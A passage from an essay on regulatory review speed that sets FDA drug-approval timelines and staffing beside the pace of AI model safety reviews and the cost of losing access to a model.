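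Delay can also do harm. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about slow approvals than about the rejection of good drugs. The economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews after 1992 brought benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. This comparison favours speed, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with inadequate warnings. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

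For AI, the balance between acting quickly and waiting depends on what the model is for. When the US government cut off access to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, organisations that were using it to repair software had to work without it for at least two weeks. A similar delay to a new chatbot personality would have barely affected users.

The FDA hired more reviewers as well as asking them to work faster. The companies' fees helped pay for the extra reviewers, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. A lab that shortens its reviews without adding testers or improving its tests has little reason to expect the same benefits.
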